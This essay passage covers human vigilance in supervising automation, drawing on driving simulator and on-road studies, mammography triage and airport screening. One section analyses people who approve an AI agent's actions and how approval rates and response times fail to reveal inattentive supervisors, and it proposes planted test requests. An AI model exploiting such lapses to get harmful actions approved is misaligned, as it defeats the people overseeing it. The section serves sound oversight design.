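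A less reliable machine can give better results overall if its supervisor catches more of the faults it misses. If a system catches 87.5 percent of faults and its supervisor catches 30 percent of the rest, together they catch 91 percent. A system that alternates between high and low reliability catches 72 percent on average, but if its supervisor catches 80 percent of the rest, the total is 94 percent. The 30 percent figure is hypothetical, but Parasuraman and his collaborators found that combined performance was better with the varying system. Still, Bainbridge's warning about trust is a good reason not to make a machine less reliable on purpose.

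Occasionally handing the task back to the person is a more practical way to vary the work. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes and then returned it to manual control. People then performed it about as well as they had before the automation. While the task was automated, they noticed only 25 to 50 percent of its small deviations, depending on the task, but nobody had asked them to respond to these.

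### Complacency and bias

People show automation complacency when they supervise an automatic system but check it too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the system's advice even when it is wrong. *Humans and Automation*, a review of how people use automatic systems, treats monitoring failures and biased decisions as possible results of relying on automation too much.

Suppose software marks a harmless spot on a mammogram as a likely cancer. A reader who examines the spot carefully and has doubts, but still calls the woman back for more tests because of the mark, shows bias without complacency. Another reader who doesn't look closely at an image because the software has marked nothing on it is complacent, even if the software is right.

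An error rate can't distinguish complacency from bias, because someone who misses a cancer that the software also missed may have barely looked, or may have seen it and deferred to the software. Recording where the reader looked would help. The distinction matters because complacent readers need a reason to look, whereas biased readers may do better if they record their own judgement before seeing the software's.

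The European Union's AI Act calls both problems automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.

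Just knowing that a system can fail may not help people much. The people in the 1992 experiment knew that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed, but those with a constant system still missed many of its failures.

### Drivers who watch the car drive

A partially automated (level 2) car controls its own speed and lane position. The driver must watch the system and take over whenever necessary (*On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*), which is close to a pure watchkeeping task.

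Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether people supervising an automated car show a vigilance decrement in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). People sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly. They detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). For example, a driver who detected 80 percent of hazards at the beginning would detect 56 percent at the end.

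In their next study, described in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), the researchers varied how demanding the watch was. Sixty licensed drivers, mostly students, sat in a simulated car travelling through fog at 60 miles an hour. Every two or four seconds they passed a car waiting at a junction and could see it for about a third of a second. They had to press a button if the car stuck out slightly into their lane, as about one in 19 did.

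Drivers' detection of hazards fell mainly between the first and second ten minutes, much as in older vigilance experiments. They detected fewer hazards when cars came faster or when they could not predict which side the next one would be on. The researchers concluded that the drivers were overloaded and their sensitivity had declined.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the decline. Detection fell by 20 percent in the most demanding version and by 6 percent in the least demanding, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers measured sensitivity with A′, which can fall just because people adopt a stricter criterion. The drivers did become stricter, and their false alarms also fell. Hazards had been almost twice as common in practice as in the main drive, so the drivers may have learnt to expect fewer.

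Other researchers put more weight on boredom. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) describes an experiment on passive fatigue by Körber and others, in which people monitored a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. The participants' pupils shrank over the session, a sign of falling arousal, and they reported more mind-wandering towards the end.

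Drivers need breaks or limits on where they can use the system if overload is the cause, and something to keep them engaged if it is underload. Chong and Baldwin describe a system that turned driving into a game and rewarded good performance, which delayed fatigue and made accidents less likely. Those drivers were steering the car themselves, so the rewards might do less for someone who only watches.

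Greenlee and his collaborators' two simulations could overstate or understate the problem on a real road. In the second, a hazard appeared about once a minute. A real system might fail far less often. If it failed once every 200 miles on average, a driver at 60 miles an hour would wait over three hours on average for a failure, and fewer than one in five 40-minute drives would include any failure. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks in published experiments on driving vigilance, and large differences between simulator and on-road studies.

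People also get worse over time when they drive themselves, so a decline during automated driving doesn't show that automation caused it. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues compared the two on real roads. People drove a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, with and without the automated systems, while the researchers timed their responses in a detection task. Performance declined more over time with automation on. The result varied between cars, and responses were slowest in the Volvo, which the researchers attribute to the design of the displays and controls.

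Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. The on-road evidence partly answers the objection from Cabrall and others. But it still comes from responses to an added task, and drivers who respond to that task more slowly may not be slower to notice a lorry braking ahead.

The best-known crash involving a supervised test car fits neither experiment well. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for doing too little to oversee its drivers or counter complacency.

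People in the 2019 simulation got worse over time even though they had handed over their phones before starting. The Tempe driver looked away from the road for long periods, and limiting the length of shifts would not necessarily prevent that. A single crash is not enough evidence to tell whether time at the wheel had made her more likely to pick up the phone.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

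An AI agent is a program that does multi-step work, such as editing files and running commands, often with a person approving or stopping its actions. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on a personal website, argues that this person is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator. The comparison seems apt for someone who reads many approval requests in a row, nearly all of them harmless.

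A high approval rate does not by itself show that a supervisor is inattentive. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and ten of its requests are harmful. A supervisor who judges every request correctly approves 99 percent of them, the same rate as one who reads none and rejects ten at random.

A supervisor who catches only five of the harmful requests and wrongly rejects five harmless ones also approves 99 percent. Like a monitor's flag rate, the same approval rate can come from very different hit rates and false-alarm rates. Someone has to know which requests were harmful to tell these supervisors apart.

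Response times give some evidence of whether supervisors read what they approve. Nobody can read a 200-word script in one second, so a supervisor who approves one that fast either has not read it or is relying on something else, such as having seen it before. But a supervisor can look at a script for a minute without understanding it.

A better test would be to plant requests known to be harmful, much as airports insert fictional threats. The planted actions must be unable to do damage, and supervisors should learn afterwards which ones were planted, because otherwise they may conclude that the agent is less trustworthy than it is, as Bainbridge warned. Planting some early in a session and others late would also show whether supervisors have a vigilance decrement.

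A company could instead ask for approval less often. If it let 900 of the harmless requests through automatically, the supervisor would see 100 requests, ten of them harmful, and each would deserve more attention. This works only if the automatic rule rarely approves a harmful request, because nobody will check the ones it approves.

### Two hundred false flags for each true one

People have less to check when they review only what a machine flags, but if signals are rare, most flags can be false even when the machine is accurate. Suppose one event in 10,000 is a signal, and the machine has a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. A million events contain 100 signals and 999,900 non-signals. The machine flags 95 of the signals and 19,998 of the non-signals, or about 210 false flags for each true one.

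The person checking the flags finds a signal in less than 0.5 percent of them. That is 47 times the share of signals in the original stream but below the 0.7 percent on Mackworth's clock, so she is still susceptible to the low-prevalence effect.

The supervisor may also start to ignore the machine. *Humans and Automation* calls the neglect of automation "disuse" and says false alarms commonly cause it. It adds that designers often ignore how rare the condition being monitored is when they balance false alarms against misses.

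The owner can reduce false flags by raising the machine's threshold. This table assumes a constant sensitivity (d′ = 3.7) and normal curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | True flags per million events | False flags per million events | False flags for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 95 | 19,998 | 210 |
| 0.1% | 73% | 73 | 1,000 | 14 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 49 | 100 | 2 |

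A stricter threshold makes the machine miss more signals, but the person and machine together may still find more. If the person recognises 60 percent of the flagged signals when one flag in 211 is true, they find 57 of the 100 signals. If the person recognises 85 percent when one flag in 15 is true, they find 62. These recognition rates are invented. To choose a threshold, the owner would have to measure the real ones as well as the machine's hit rate.

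Whether 210 false flags are too many depends on how much work each one creates. At an airport, a 2 percent false-alarm rate would mean searching one harmless bag in 50. Screeners in the long field study already rejected 11 or 12 percent of bags, so a checkpoint might cope with the extra searches. A security team that needs an hour to investigate each flag could not keep up, since 20,000 flags would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

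The airport also has to decide whether a screener may dismiss a flag after looking at the X-ray. If she may, she will prevent many needless searches but sometimes clear a real threat. If officers search every flagged bag by hand, a screener who doubts the machine can't dismiss a correct flag, but the officers can still miss the object.

With either rule, the person can see the five signals that the machine missed only if she also inspects the unflagged bags. If she does, she is back to watching every bag for rare signals, and she is also tempted to assume that an unflagged bag is safe.

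### Sorting cases by risk

A machine can also sort cases so that people spend more time on the risky ones. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have a cancer that is visible on their mammograms, and the software puts 1,000 women in a high-risk group that includes 54 of the 60. Cancer is visible in 5.4 percent of the high-risk group, compared with 0.6 percent of all the women. People reading the high-risk group's mammograms should therefore be more likely to expect a cancer, and less likely to miss one.

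The effect is reversed in the low-risk group, where only six of the 9,000 women have cancer, or one in 1,500. If nobody reads their mammograms, all six cancers go undetected. If one person reads them and finds half the cancers, each cancer found takes 3,000 readings. Using two readers for the high-risk group and one for the rest takes 11,000 readings, compared with 20,000 if two people read every mammogram.

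In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those that software rated highest risk. The radiologists could also see the software's marks on suspicious areas. They found more cancers this way than with ordinary double reading, and did over 40 percent fewer readings.

The trial is good evidence that the arrangement as a whole worked, but it cannot show why. The readers may have done better because cancers were more common in the group they read twice, because the software pointed to places they would have overlooked, or because they knew which cases deserved more time. The trial also doesn't show that clinics could leave low-risk mammograms unread, since a person looked at every one.

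Clinics that rely on such sorting need to keep checking the cases that the software rates as safe. If drift makes the software less accurate, more cancers will end up in the group that gets the least attention, and the people reading those scans will have little reason to suspect a problem. Cancers that women discover between screening rounds give a delayed measure of what screening missed, and in MASAI they were no more common with the software than without it.
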